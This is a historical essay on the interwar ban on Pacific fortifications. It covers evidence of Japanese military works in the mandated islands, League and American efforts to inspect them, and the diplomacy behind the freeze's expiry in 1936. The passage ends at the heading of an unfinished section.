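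This is some of the best evidence of deliberate concealment because it comes from Japan's own spending records rather than anyone's memory. Some of the lighthouses may still have been genuine, since ships need lights among reefs and atolls. These may include the one Milo saw on Moen in 1938, although guns soon surrounded it.

The lighthouses were part of a sudden rise in spending. In the year from 15 November 1940, Japan allotted at least 15.6 million yen to the Marianas, more than in the previous seven years combined. The total for the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls was at least 121 million yen, or about $28 million. The Marianas received only about an eighth of that, so most of the new work was further south and east.

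According to the Saipan records, about 700,000 yen went to a naval stores branch with ammunition sheds, and about 800,000 to radio stations, direction finders and barracks for their operators. In September 1941 another 1.5 million yen paid for barracks, torpedo stores, workshops and air-raid shelters. The order for the 1941 buildings assigned them to two combat units, a base force and a defence force.

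### What the tribunal found

The tribunal concluded that Japan had been preparing for war in the islands, in breach of its mandate, both before and after August 1936, when its leading ministers adopted a policy of expansion. It based this conclusion on the works on Saipan and on Japan's efforts to keep foreigners away. For 1937, it also cited the fuel tanks, an airstrip on Peleliu, military installations at Truk, and ten-inch guns that Japan had brought in and stored.

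The finding is stronger for 1937 than for earlier years, but some of the details for 1937 rest on one witness each. Among the excerpts that Quilliam read, only the statement of Elias Sablan, a foreman on Saipan, mentions stored guns in 1937. Sablan said that the guns arrived around that year and stayed in warehouses until the Japanese set them up in 1939 and 1940. Likewise, only Nachuo's doubtful account of Eten puts military works at Truk in 1937.

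The judges also wrote that the islands came under naval administration on 29 January 1937. The Japanese record describes a more limited change. On 20 January the Privy Council, which advised the Emperor, considered a bill to let serving naval officers hold posts in the South Seas Government. According to the minutes in the proceedings of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, these officers would run transport and communications. The rest of the civil government stayed in place.

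According to the minutes, Murakami, the official who reported on the bill, said that the islands had become important to national defence, and that their harbours, roads, aviation and communications required attention to the navy's "convenience and military circumstances". He also described a multi-year plan to settle the islands and develop their industries. So Japanese officials privately regarded the same works as useful for both defence and civilian development. The minutes do not mention guns or forts.

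Japan's secrecy about the islands makes the other evidence of military building more believable, but it doesn't show what Japan built or when. Quilliam relied heavily on this secrecy. From 1933 the shipping company that served the islands followed government instructions to turn foreigners away, and he argued that Japan could have had no legitimate reason for this. That goes too far, because a navy may want to hide its exercises and surveys as well as its construction, and neither the mandate nor Article XIX banned exercises. One of the company's letters, from November 1935, explained that no foreigner at all could travel during naval manoeuvres.

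### When is an airfield a naval base?

After the war, Japanese spokesmen said the airfields and other works had peaceful purposes. Crowl called this a flimsy pretence. But his best evidence is the spending of 1940 and 1941, which does not establish what Japan intended when it began building Aslito airfield in 1934.

Some later historians have been more cautious than the tribunal. Thomas Wilds, in a 1955 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, dated the real work of fortification to the last years before Pearl Harbor. Mark Peattie's *Nan'yo* (1988), a history of Japanese rule in the islands, took a broadly similar view. In his view, the airfields and harbours of the mid-1930s could serve both commerce and the navy, so they were poor proof of fortification.

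The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the mandate banned military bases, naval bases and fortifications without defining them. An empty runway is not a fortification in the ordinary sense, since it does not defend anything. Whether it is a base depends on who uses it and what facilities support them.

Counting any runway that a bomber could use as a fortification would have banned almost all civil aviation in the islands, which the mandate also expected Japan to develop. Counting only guns and bombs would have let Japan finish an entire air base and bring in the weapons at the last moment. This was a real danger, since Japanese aircraft from Saipan bombed Guam on the first day of the war.

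In the 1939 debate over Guam, Americans disagreed about the same question of what counted as a fortification. The seaplane base at Tanapag was a fortification in 1935 by the standard of those who opposed the Guam works, but not by the standard of those who supported them. Even by the supporters' standard, it could still have been a naval base, which the mandate also banned.

A better test seems to be whether a project went beyond what trade needed and whether the navy controlled it. Peleliu in early 1936 is unclear on both counts, since a civilian official ordered the work and nobody had yet used the airfield. Tanapag is more suspicious, and by 1940 it was plainly a naval air base. Jose Pangelinan, who carted building materials there that year, saw bombs in a concrete shelter, between 15 and 25 large seaplanes, and some smaller warplanes. But he had been living on another island since 1935,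 so he could not describe the base's early years. The hidden fuel tanks of 1937 are the first project that is hard to explain by trade.

Japan may have planned the earlier airfields with war in mind, and the Privy Council minutes make that more likely. But planning to use a civil airfield in a future war is different from having a working base. While Article XIX was in force, the known works in the mandated islands were a few airfields under construction and a seaplane base. They gave Japan a useful start but fell short of the chain of finished fortresses that many Americans imagined.

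### The works and the rules

The mandate's ban on fortification, not Article XIX, applied to the mandated islands. It did not end when Japan's withdrawal from the League took effect in March 1935, or when the naval treaty expired. Crowl points out that Japan could not release itself from its obligations by leaving the League, and Japan had made the same promise separately to the United States in their 1922 convention. Digging fuel tanks on Saipan was therefore as unlawful in 1937 as it would have been in 1927.

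Guerrero said that in 1939 the authorities sent labourers from Saipan to build an air base on Marcus Island, a remote Japanese possession east of the Bonins. Neither ban applied there, because Marcus was not part of the mandate and Article XIX did not name it. Even if the article's reference to the Bonins had covered Marcus, the article had already lapsed.

| Date | Work | Evidence | Rule it would have broken |
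|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 to 1936 | New forts or naval bases on the listed islands | None of any weight; Japan announced a halt on the Bonins and Oshima | Article XIX |
| 1932 or 1933 | First naval works on Saipan | Weak: two uncertain dates | The mandate, if the works were naval |
| 1934 | Start of Aslito airfield, Saipan | Good for the airfield, weak for its original purpose | The mandate, if Japan built it as a base |
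| 1935 | Tanapag seaplane base, Saipan | Good for the base, fair for naval use from the start | Probably the mandate |
| 1936 | Work on Peleliu airfield, Palau | Good: a labourer's own account | The mandate, if Japan built it as a base |
| 1937 | Hidden fuel tanks at Tanapag | Fairly strong: two accounts agree | Very probably the mandate |
| 1937 | Eten airfield and gun, Truk | Weak: one account with a mistaken date for radar | The mandate, certainly if the gun was there |
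| 1939 | Air base on Marcus Island | One account | None |
| 1939 to 1941 | Guns at Truk, Palau and Saipan | Strong: many accounts, and spending records for Saipan | The mandate |
| 1939 to 1941 | Airfields in the Marshalls | Good: several accounts | The mandate, if Japan built them as bases |
| From November 1940 | Lookout posts funded as "lighthouses" | Strong: Japanese spending records | The mandate |
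| November and December 1941 | Use of the Bonins as an anchorage for the attack on Guam | Strong: soldiers' diaries | None |

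## Could the other powers have found out?

Most of the evidence about what Japan built comes from witnesses and documents that the Allies reached only after capturing the islands. Before the war, other governments had to rely on Japan's reports to the League of Nations, the few foreigners who got in, and their own spies. These sources mostly indicated, correctly, that Japan had no forts in the mandated islands during the freeze. But nobody could check this well enough to trust it, and the same sources would probably have missed much of what Japan built afterward.

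### Questions in Geneva

The Permanent Mandates Commission questioned a Japanese representative about each of Japan's yearly reports, as it did with other powers that held mandates. In late September 1924, for example, France delivered its report on Syria and the Lebanon, and the Commission discussed it with the French representative over two days at the end of October (League of Nations, 1924). The Commission could not visit the territories it supervised and could only compare a report with earlier reports, budgets and newspapers.

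Japan's reports were detailed. Heneman relied on them heavily in 1931 and could describe the islands' schools, common crimes and budget surplus. He also knew Japan was deepening some of the harbours. But the reports described the civil government, whose budget was separate from Japan's own, so works the navy paid for did not have to appear in them.

The Commission first inquired into naval bases after William Martin wrote in the *Journal de Genève* in February 1932 that Japan had installed submarine bases in the islands (Evans, 1935, *The Japanese Mandate Naval Base Question*). The Japanese representative denied it, and his government confirmed the denial in writing. When London's *Daily Herald* printed a similar story the next January, Stanley Bruce, the Australian minister in London, answered it by quoting the Commission's minutes, according to *Short-Lived Stir* (1933), a newspaper report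 on Papers Past. The minutes contained only Japan's own assurance.

Harbour spending gave the Commission more evidence to examine. In November 1934 the Japanese representative, Ito, admitted that Japan had spent £80,000 rebuilding four harbours in 1933, according to the Southland Times' *Pacific Islands* (1934). The press report *Commission's Report* (National Library of New Zealand) records that William Rappard, the Swiss member, asked about individual items, including £8,750 for a pier at Saipan and £12,500 for an anchorage at Palau. Ito replied that more ships were using the ports and that regular services now ran from Japan. The Commission told the League's Council that the spending seemed "somewhat disproportionate to the volume of commercial activity" and asked for more details.

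The sums Japan spent on the four harbours in 1933 were too small for a fleet base. The naval base at Singapore eventually cost about 750 times as much. The money could have paid for something smaller, such as ramps and workshops for seaplanes.

Ito was less convincing about the large aerodrome at Saipan. He said aircraft there could study the atmosphere and the fisheries, according to *Japan's Policy in Pacific*, a report on Papers Past. Members suggested Japan could easily prove its sincerity by letting foreign ships call and inspect the islands. Ito did not reply. The Italian chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, then said Japan should give unrestricted access if it wanted to end the suspicion.

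The questioning went no better in 1935. *Suspicions Baseless* (1935), in the Ashburton Guardian, reported that in September Christian Lange of Norway called Japan's explanations unconvincing because Japan was spending more than civil purposes required. At the October hearing Ito denied that the islands were fortified, defended the harbour spending as reasonable and evaded questions about their strategic value. *No Fortifications* (1935), in the Taranaki Daily News, called the examination fruitless. Ito also hinted that Japan might stop working with the League if it discriminated against Japanese trade with other mandates. Japan's withdrawal from the League had taken effect seven months earlier, so the Commission could question a representative only as long as Japan chose to send one.

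In November 1936 the members questioned Ito for five hours and learned nothing beyond what was in the written report. According to the Ashburton Guardian (1936), his denials were so stubborn that they did not ask about fortifications. Japan ended its remaining cooperation with the League's bodies in 1938, so no Japanese representative had to explain the guns that arrived in 1939.

### Ellis, Price and other visitors

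American intelligence on the islands went through three stages, according to the historian Dirk Ballendorf, whose work King summarises in *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937*. Until 1922 officers mostly interviewed people who had travelled there. One businessman thought Jaluit, in the Marshalls, looked "military", and a German missionary in China reported dry docks and coal at Truk. German priests living in the islands reported small military forces but no fortifications. From 1922 to 1929 the navy used agents who posed as traders or scientists. In the 1930s it also monitored radio traffic and mail, and in 1941 it sent aircraft over the islands.

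The best-known agent was Major Earl Ellis of the US Marine Corps. In early 1921 he wrote a plan for capturing the islands in a war with Japan, and the head of the Marine Corps approved it that July. Ellis then got permission to go there as a civilian. According to a short biography in the 1992 Marine Corps reprint of his *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia*, he spent time in hospital in Japan on the way, with alcohol poisoning and kidney disease, and the Japanese watched him closely in the islands. In May 1923 the Japanese announced that he had died on Koror, in Palau.

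Some people suspected that the Japanese had killed Ellis, but according to the biography, the most likely cause was drink and kidney disease. No report from his journey is known. His plan later won praise for anticipating the American campaign of the Second World War, but he wrote it before he left, so it is not evidence of what he saw.

Another agent, the naturalist Hans Hornbostel, did report back. He thought that unusually large amounts of oil and petrol were coming ashore on Saipan, and that the nearby island of Rota would make a good airfield. The fuel could have been for a naval store or a growing sugar industry, and his comment about Rota concerned only what Japan might build there.

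The journalist Willard Price saw much more of the islands in four months there, which he described in *Japan's Island Wall*, published by the Spectator in 1936. He saw no fortifications, and even islanders who bitterly disliked Japanese rule could not tell him of any. He also thought the Commission was wrong to suspect the harbour works at Saipan. Japan was spending 1.5 million yen to blast a channel through the reef and build a pier for 4,000-ton ships. The island exported more than 10 million yen of sugar a year, and ships sometimes had to wait ten days for water calm enough to load it. An enemy battleship could also fire straight into the lagoon from the open sea.

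Price worried more about harbours where Japan was spending almost nothing. He thought Truk's reef and high islands made it a natural naval base. At Palau, officials took him by launch across a deep basin that could hold at least fifty large ships. Merchant ships could not enter it, but Japanese warships occasionally anchored there.

Price's report on guns fits the later evidence, which contains no reliable account of guns in the islands before 1937. His judgement of Saipan was too confident, because he considered it only as a harbour for large warships. Seaplanes need much less protection, and Japan completed a seaplane base there in 1935. Price mentions neither that base nor the island's airfield, though he does describe a new airport at Palau for the mail service from Tokyo. He may have thought the works on Saipan were civilian, or the officials may not have shown them to him.

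In 1937 a Norwegian captain, Alfred Parker, reached the Marshalls by accident when his ship sank near Majuro. The American consul at Yokohama passed on his story in *The Consul at Yokohama (Boyce) to the Secretary of State*. The police on Jaluit questioned Parker 21 times in about four weeks, apparently because they thought he was a spy. He saw three destroyers and an aircraft carrier in the harbour but no sign of fortifications. The ship that took him to Japan stopped at Kusaie, Ponape, Truk and Saipan, where the police would not let him land. From the deck he saw a large airport under construction on Kusaie.

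Parker also repeated an account from Carl Heine, a missionary who had lived in the islands for 48 years. Japanese naval officers had told Heine that they planned to capture Guam immediately if war came. Boyce could not verify any of this, but the prediction about Guam was correct. Parker's most useful information therefore came from a conversation and concerned Japan's intentions, which a photograph of the harbour or a count of its guns would not have revealed.

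### Requests to send a ship

Japan's 1922 convention with the United States opened the islands' waters to American merchant ships. But according to King, the port regulations were so complicated that in practice they kept foreign shipping out. Warships needed Japan's consent to enter.

An early dispute concerned a solar eclipse in February 1934. Newspapers reported that Japan had refused to let an American warship take astronomers to the Marianas, but William Phillips, the Acting Secretary of State, said that Japan had offered to carry them in one of its own ships and that the Americans had later given up the expedition. The offer would have let the astronomers do their work without letting the US Navy see the islands.

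In mid-1936 Washington tried again. For several years it had let two Japanese government ships visit harbours in Alaska and the Aleutians that were closed to foreign trade. The Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, explained why in a telegram that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. He hoped that what the Japanese saw would remove any suspicion that the United States was breaking the naval treaty. He now wanted Japan to invite the destroyer *Alden* to the mandated islands, including the larger closed ports.

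Hull asked the ambassador, Joseph Grew, to present the invitation as his own idea. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936), Grew thought the chances of success were small but agreed to try. He proposed to see the foreign minister at home to reduce the risk of publicity. Japan never answered, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Before Pearl Harbour* (1943). In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* (1936), Phillips concluded on 7 August that the *Alden* had no prospect of an invitation. The same day, the State Department refused to let a Japanese training ship enter a Hawaiian harbour that was not an official port of entry.

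The US Navy's next request was more modest. It asked for the *Gold Star*, a cargo ship, to visit Truk, Palau and Saipan, as well as Miike in Japan itself. Japan allowed only Miike (Neville, 1936, *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*). Hull (1936), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Japan (Neville)*, offered Japan a polite way to reconsider. Japan had declared the other three places open ports in 1922 and had often said that American government ships could visit such ports, so he would assume that the dates had been inconvenient. He proposed new ones, with two days at each port. Japan still did not agree, and the U.S. State Department's *Refusal of Japanese Government to authorize visit by United States Navy vessel* lists correspondence on the subject from 1937.

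### What the secrecy showed

The Tokyo prosecutors inferred Japan's guilt from its secrecy. That inference works only if Japan would have been more open with nothing illegal to hide, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Japan began restricting foreign ships soon after it took the islands in 1914, about twenty years before major work started on Saipan's airfield. King thinks the port rules were probably meant to protect Japanese trade. Japan also had good reason to distrust visitors, since Ellis had arrived in disguise after writing a plan to invade. A navy may also want to hide its weaknesses as much as its strengths, and if Truk had no guns, Japan had reason to hide that from American war planners.

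Price noticed that Japanese in the islands sometimes tried to impress the inhabitants by hinting that fortifications existed. He suspected that Japan gave the Commission vague answers because it did not mind if foreign governments also thought the islands had some defences.

The later restrictions, on passengers from 1933 and on the *Gold Star* in 1936, are more suspicious. Japan may have started building things it did not want others to see, or it may only have been hiding naval exercises. The refusals were a reason to suspect Japan, and by 1937 the suspicion was probably correct, but they could not show whether it had built a battery, a fuel tank or nothing.

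The evidence more strongly supports the claim that keeping foreigners out bred suspicion even when there was little to find. No good evidence has emerged for the submarine bases that newspapers reported in 1932 and 1933. *Alleged Fortification*, on Papers Past, reports that in September 1933 *The Times* traced rumours about the mandated islands to Japan's refusal to let an Anglican bishop visit the Bonins because they were a fortified area. The Bonins were not mandated islands, and Japan's existing forts there were legal, but secrecy about them had been taken as a sign of illegal forts in the mandated islands.

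Poor excuses for keeping visitors out made matters worse. The Southland Times reported in 1934 that Japan had kept the Anglican bishop off Saipan because it did not allow Christian missionaries in the islands. But Heneman had described Protestant and Catholic mission schools there, and Heine had been in the islands for decades. According to *Pacific Menace*, on Papers Past, the *Daily Herald* was claiming by November 1933 that the United States would spend £100,000 on a year-long aerial survey of the Pacific, supposedly for science but really to look for Japanese bases. The same newspaper had revived the submarine story in January.

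Openness would not have ended all the suspicion, however. Visits could have disproved stories about existing bases, but Truk would still have been a useful harbour. Price found no forts in four months of looking around, yet he came home gravely concerned about the islands. In February 1933, as Japan prepared to leave the League, its naval authorities described the islands as the empire's "life line at sea" and said that Japan would stake its existence on keeping them. The American naval attaché, Johnson, sent the statement to Washington in *The Naval Attaché in Japan (Johnson) to the Chief of Naval Operations*.

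### An inspection in 1925, 1935 or 1940

An inspection's findings would have depended on the inspectors' powers as well as its date. The crew of a ship that stayed two days in port, like the *Gold Star*, would have seen the harbour and perhaps the town. Inspectors who could choose their islands, open warehouses, read building plans and question labourers would have learned far more.

In 1925, either kind of visit would almost certainly have found no forts and no naval base. The Japanese navy had handed the islands over to civilian officials, and the main harbour improvements had not started. The military had been making surveys and plans for using the islands in wartime since 1921, but those would have been in offices in Japan. An early inspection would have been useful mainly for providing charts and photographs that later inspectors could compare with what they saw.

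Inspectors on Saipan in 1935 would have found a pier, a dredged channel, a seaplane base and an airfield under construction, and probably no guns. Some would have called this ordinary development and others the beginnings of a naval base. Building plans might have settled the argument. The archaeologist D. Colt Denfeld, whom King quotes, found that most buildings at places like Aslito airfield were designed to be bombproof and that some were for assembling torpedoes, which has no civil use. But Japan kept building at these sites for years, so it is unclear how many of those plans existed in 1935.

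In 1940, a thorough search would very probably have found guns at Truk and Palau, and probably on Saipan. A port call could easily have missed them, because some stood on hilltops or on islands far from the main anchorage. Parker's voyage shows how little someone on a passing ship might see. He stopped at Saipan in the year that labourers were burying fuel tanks there, and the consul's account of what he saw does not mention them.

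Advance notice would have weakened any inspection. One islander testified that guns were stored in Saipan's warehouses from about 1937. If this is true, inspectors without the right to open locked warehouses could have missed them for two years.

A duty to admit inspectors regularly might have been more valuable than anything the inspectors found. Japan had no clear obligation to receive the *Alden*, so its silence could have meant almost anything. If a treaty had required Japan to let inspectors into Saipan every year, a refusal in 1937 would itself have been a breach. Japan would have had to delay its building, hide it better or openly break the agreement, and any of these would have helped the other powers more than another denial in Geneva.

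### Whether the Americans and British would have agreed

The United States came fairly close to offering inspection of its own islands. The Aleutians were under the freeze, and Hull let Japanese ships into closed harbours there partly so that the Japanese could look around. But Washington could withdraw this favour and wanted to control the visits. In 1933 it objected when the *Hakuho Maru*, a Japanese fisheries ship, called at Attu without permission. A Japanese diplomat blamed bad weather, a shortage of fresh water and engine trouble, according to *Memorandum by Mr. Lawrence E. Salisbury*.

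In April 1937 Japan asked for the same ship to visit harbours on Attu, Amchitka and Atka to study seals. The American government refused because it had no evidence that seals went there and generally kept foreign government ships out of harbours that were not ports of entry, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Saito)*. Japan's treatment of the *Alden* and *Gold Star* may have influenced the decision. The freeze had also expired, so the United States no longer had any reason to demonstrate compliance.

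The Americans could easily allow access to the Aleutians because there was so little there to hide. Manila Bay would have been much harder to open, since an inspector's list of the guns, magazines and tunnels on Corregidor would have been very useful to a Japanese attacker. Hawaii was outside the freeze, and the Americans would not let even a training ship into a minor harbour there.

There is less direct evidence about Britain. Its voluntary notice about the Hong Kong aerodrome suggests that it might have accepted a duty to report new works. Letting Japanese officers examine Hong Kong's coast guns would have been a much larger concession. In 1934, according to the Southland Times, the British were not pressing for action against Japan either, because they thought no government had yet heard anything serious enough to justify it. A general right for the League to inspect mandates would also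 have applied to those held by Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 proposal shows how far inspection was from American thinking. He wanted the powers to remove all fortifications and weapons from the Pacific islands, a much more drastic step than Article XIX. *Memorandum by President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State* specified that the agreement would not provide for joint enforcement, and it did not mention inspection. Grew opposed any such step at the time, according to a note to the letter by Hornbeck, in *The Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs (Hornbeck)*.

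In 1922 the three powers might have agreed to exchange port visits, and perhaps to announce new works. Japan had less to hide then, and the Americans later offered something similar in the Aleutians. Such visits could have dispelled many of the early rumours. Finding the guns of 1939 would have required a right to search, which probably none of the three would have granted on its own islands.

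## Why the freeze ended in 1936

Japan ended Article XIX because it wanted to get rid of the 5:5:3 ratio. Its navy wanted naval equality with the United States, and no party could drop one part of the treaty and keep the rest, so the freeze on fortifications expired along with the limits on battleships. Suspicion about the mandated islands played little part. When American officials met in September 1936 to decide whether to save the freeze as a separate agreement, none of the remarks Pell recorded concerned secret forts.

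### The Japanese navy against the ratio

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew during the 1920s. Opposition was strongest on the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry favoured arms limitation. The dispute became public in 1930, when Prime Minister Hamaguchi's cabinet signed the London treaty on smaller warships over the objections of the navy's chief of staff. Opponents accused the cabinet of usurping the Emperor's right to command the armed forces. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the public and Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen, supported Hamaguchi, and Japan ratified the treaty that October.

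During 1933 the navy forced the senior officers who had backed Hamaguchi into early retirement, according to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*. New regulations also made the chief of staff responsible for deciding the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule him. In mid-1934 a Captain Shimomura told the American naval attaché in Tokyo that no delegate who signed a treaty keeping the existing ratio could return to Japan and live. He was thinking of the assassinations that followed the 1930 treaty.

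Japan's navy also had a practical reason to leave the treaties. By the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons short of its limit under the London treaty, while the United States was about 157,000 tons short. Hall considers the two fleets effectively equal at that point because the Americans had built so little. In March 1934 Roosevelt signed a law authorising 102 more warships by 1942. If the treaties had continued, Japan's position would have worsened every year even if every country had complied.

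In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that the navy acted rationally, since its job was to oppose limits that endangered the country. He blames the political system, which let the navy impose its view on a government that should have put diplomacy first. He seems right about the government but too generous to the navy, because American industry could far outbuild Japan's and would be free to do so without a treaty.

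Senior Japanese naval officers were less united than they looked. An American naval attaché's report, published by the State Department, describes a moderate group of admirals who hoped to soften younger officers' demands over time. Kato Kanji and several other admirals supported the younger men. The attaché suspected that Osumi, the Navy Minister, sided with them partly to keep order in the fleet. In June 1934, according to Hall, every officer of captain's rank or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty. The petition warned that younger officers might otherwise take "more hasty and less considered action", so some officers may have signed because they feared a mutiny.

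By then the navy had committed itself in public. *Return to great power competition* describes how the navy had long left the argument to friendly journalists but began to campaign in its own name in mid-1933. The Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934) reported that in January the Navy Minister told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would demand a change in the ratios within the year.

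### Parity and distance

Japan presented the demand in London in October 1934, in talks to prepare for a naval conference the next year. It proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for every navy. It also wanted to abolish the ships it considered offensive, namely battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers. The Americans were willing to cut all the fleets by a fifth, or to keep them as they were, but not to change the ratio.

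Norman Davis, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that Japan's plan would have replaced the 5:5:3 ratio with 5:5:5 or 3:3:3 (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). He said equal fleets would have made Japan superior because the powers differed in their needs and vulnerability.

American planners' rule of thumb about distance implied that an American fleet equal to Japan's would have arrived off Japan from Hawaii with only 66 to 70 per cent of the Japanese strength. Japan could answer that its own fleet would have been just as weak off Hawaii, so equal navies would have made both countries safe at home. But the Americans also had to defend the Philippines and guard a second ocean, and while Article XIX lasted they could not shorten the voyage by building up a base at Guam. Parity and the freeze together would have given Japan both of the things its delegates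 had to choose between in 1921.

As a compromise, the British offered to recognise Japan's equality in principle if each power would declare its building plans voluntarily, on the understanding that Japan's plans would keep it near the old ratio. On 19 November Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador, replied that Japan could not accept equality in name only. Two days later he added that some other parts of the Washington system, including the ban on fortifications, were open to negotiation. This is the best evidence that in 1934 Japan objected to the ratio and not to Article XIX.

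### From notice to expiry

On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave formal notice that it would end the treaty at the close of 1936. In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Hull regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

Article XXIII of the treaty required the parties to hold a conference if one of them denounced it, and Britain cited this rule in its invitation of October 1935. By then the British Cabinet expected no agreement on the size of fleets. According to Hall, it went ahead with the conference partly so that Japan, Italy and France would take the blame for the failure.

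The conference opened on 9 December. Japan again proposed the common upper limit. It offered to let Britain exceed the limit because of Britain's wider responsibilities, but insisted on parity with the United States. No other delegation would accept this even as a basis for discussion. Davis and Craigie, the Foreign Office's specialist on naval limitation, tried to arrange a truce of a few years but failed.

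The Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. In the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936), a Japanese spokesman promised that his country would not start a building race, but called the ratio unfair and said that American construction up to the treaty limits caused unease. According to an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, British and American leaders took the news calmly and were confident of winning any race, and the *Washington Post* wrote that there was "no cause for excitement".

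On 25 March the United States, France and most of the British Empire signed a new treaty. It limited the size of ships and guns and required yearly notice of building plans, but it did not limit the number of ships. It also did not replace Article XIX, so the freeze would end in nine months.

### Two British reasons for one proposal

Britain had already tried to keep the freeze. Early in 1936 Craigie told Davis that if Article XIX lapsed, the British government would come under great pressure at home to fortify Hong Kong, which would alarm Japan and give it a pretext to fortify Formosa. The Admiralty, however, had hinted to the Americans that it was indifferent to renewal but thought the article might be useful for bargaining.

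Davis would not discuss preserving the freeze. He thought it had been "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had broken in three or four places, and that it was illogical to rescue one link just after Japan had left the conference. Craigie said his government would consider the matter and might consult the others later.

In September the British formally proposed to Washington and Tokyo that the three powers renew Article XIX as a separate treaty, amended to let them modernise and extend their existing fortifications. Davis noticed that the British, who in the winter had wanted the freeze in order to resist pressure to fortify Hong Kong, now wanted it amended so that they could fortify the colony.

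The two positions may not have been as far apart as Davis thought. A government that expected to have to do something at Hong Kong could have wanted permission to improve the guns there while still keeping Japan from building on new islands. But the amendment would have helped Hong Kong, Manila Bay, Formosa and the Pescadores, which had fortifications to extend, much more than Guam. The navy had abandoned Guam's only battery years before, so the island would probably have had to stay unfortified.

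### The American meeting

Later that month, Davis called together officials from the State, War and Navy Departments to settle the reply. The officers had almost no wish to build new fortifications once the freeze expired. Admiral Standley, the head of the navy, said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them and that it was absurd to talk of doing so now. General Embick said the army considered the islands indefensible. He thought they would be a burden in a war with Japan, described Corregidor as a refuge where the flag might be kept flying, and saw no purpose in sending better guns there.

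Embick also distrusted the British. He doubted that they seriously meant to fortify Hong Kong, because it was open to attack from the mainland and holding it would mean controlling a huge area of China. He suspected them of trying to draw the United States into a negotiation and leave it "holding the bag".

Davis feared a wider pact. He expected talks on Article XIX to lead quickly to a proposal for a non-aggression treaty between the United States, Britain and Japan, which would restrict the Americans and the British while leaving Japan free to deal with the Soviet Union. He thought Britain might agree in return for concessions in China, and pointed out that Yoshida, the new Japanese ambassador in London, was seeking a general agreement with the British.

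This guess about the 1936 proposal had some basis. Hall describes how Neville Chamberlain, who ran the British Treasury, pressed for a non-aggression pact with Japan in the summer of 1934, hoping to save money on the navy. The Foreign Office listed many objections, and the Japanese foreign minister was friendly but vague when the British ambassador raised it. The idea died that November. Dooman, the State Department's specialist on Japan, reported that the American embassy in Tokyo still thought it worth watching for an Anglo-Japanese alliance. He was sceptical, because Japan would want access to markets that mattered more to Britain than its interests in China did.

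Davis himself raised the two main points in favour of accepting, but nobody took up either one. He said that agreement might encourage Britain to strengthen its position in the Far East, and that Japan might read a refusal as hostility.

The United States had granted the freeze in 1922 as a concession, and Dooman thought it should not do so again without getting something in return. He also expected the country to face a totally new situation in the Far East in about ten years, roughly when the Philippines were due to become independent, and did not want to limit its options until then. Standley agreed with Davis that they should decline, because the Japanese were evidently "trying to work up a trade".

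### The refusal of 24 September

In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, Hull reported what the department had told the British chargé d'affaires in Washington on 24 September. The United States could not join in negotiating a renewal of Article XIX unless Britain had other reasons to offer. It had accepted the article as one part of a general bargain, but Japan had since denounced the naval treaty, left the London conference and refused to adhere to the treaty of March 1936. With so much unsettled in the Far East, it seemed unwise to the department to "crystallize one aspect of the situation".

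The reply ended with an assurance that the United States had no desire to alter the status quo in Pacific fortifications and "no present intention" of doing so. For the time being, this offered much of what a renewal would have given, but the Americans could change their minds without breaking a promise.

A *Christian Science Monitor* article, available on Papers Past, states that the American government kept the refusal secret until after the presidential election in November, and that the navy's wish to build bases in the Aleutians was important in the decision. The amended freeze would have allowed better defences at Manila but no new bases in the Aleutians. Naval experts had reportedly assured the White House that Japan was already making full use of its Pacific bases and could gain little if the freeze expired.

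The story is plausible because the navy did later build in the Aleutians. But Pell's record of the meeting does not mention them, and Standley said at the meeting that there was nothing to fortify apart from Manila and Corregidor. The Aleutians may have mattered to some naval planners without deciding the question.

### Japan's answer

The British government made its proposal public on 7 October. The New Zealand Herald reported that the Japanese government was thought to approve of the proposal's aim but would consider its reply carefully. The Bonins, the Loochoos and Formosa were vital to Japan's home defence, while the freeze restricted Britain and the United States only in distant possessions. US Navy Secretary Claude Swanson said that fortifications must be met with fortifications.

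Japan then delayed its reply. On 18 November the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that only the United States had replied, according to Hansard (1936). Members pressed him again three weeks later, after Japan had signed a pact with Germany, and Hansard records that he had nothing to add about a Japanese reply. When one member asked whether the pact made the matter more important, Eden said only that the government was fully aware of its importance.

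Japan's answer reached the public through newspapers. In late December Tokyo's *Asahi* reported that Japan would not renew Article XIX and wanted a new agreement suited to changed conditions. The Press' *Fortifications in Pacific* (1936) reported that Japan would object that the treaty kept it from fortifying islands 500 miles from its shores while the United States could fortify Hawaii, 2,400 miles from its own. Tokyo had made the same complaint in January 1922. A newer argument was that modern fleets could strike much further, which made the old boundaries unreasonable. The Manawatu Times' *Japanese Insistence on New Basis* (1937) reported that on 4 January 1937, after the treaty had expired, a Japanese news agency announced that any talks must start from "an entirely new basis". It is unclear whether Japan ever sent London a formal reply.

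Some Americans believed that Japan had prompted the British proposal, but there is little evidence for this. When a State Department official asked the British chargé whether the Japanese had recently enquired about renewal, the chargé did not know. Japan presumably wanted the Americans to stay out of Guam, but by December they had refused, so Japan had nothing to gain by agreeing to keep the Bonins as they were.

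### Why nobody saved it

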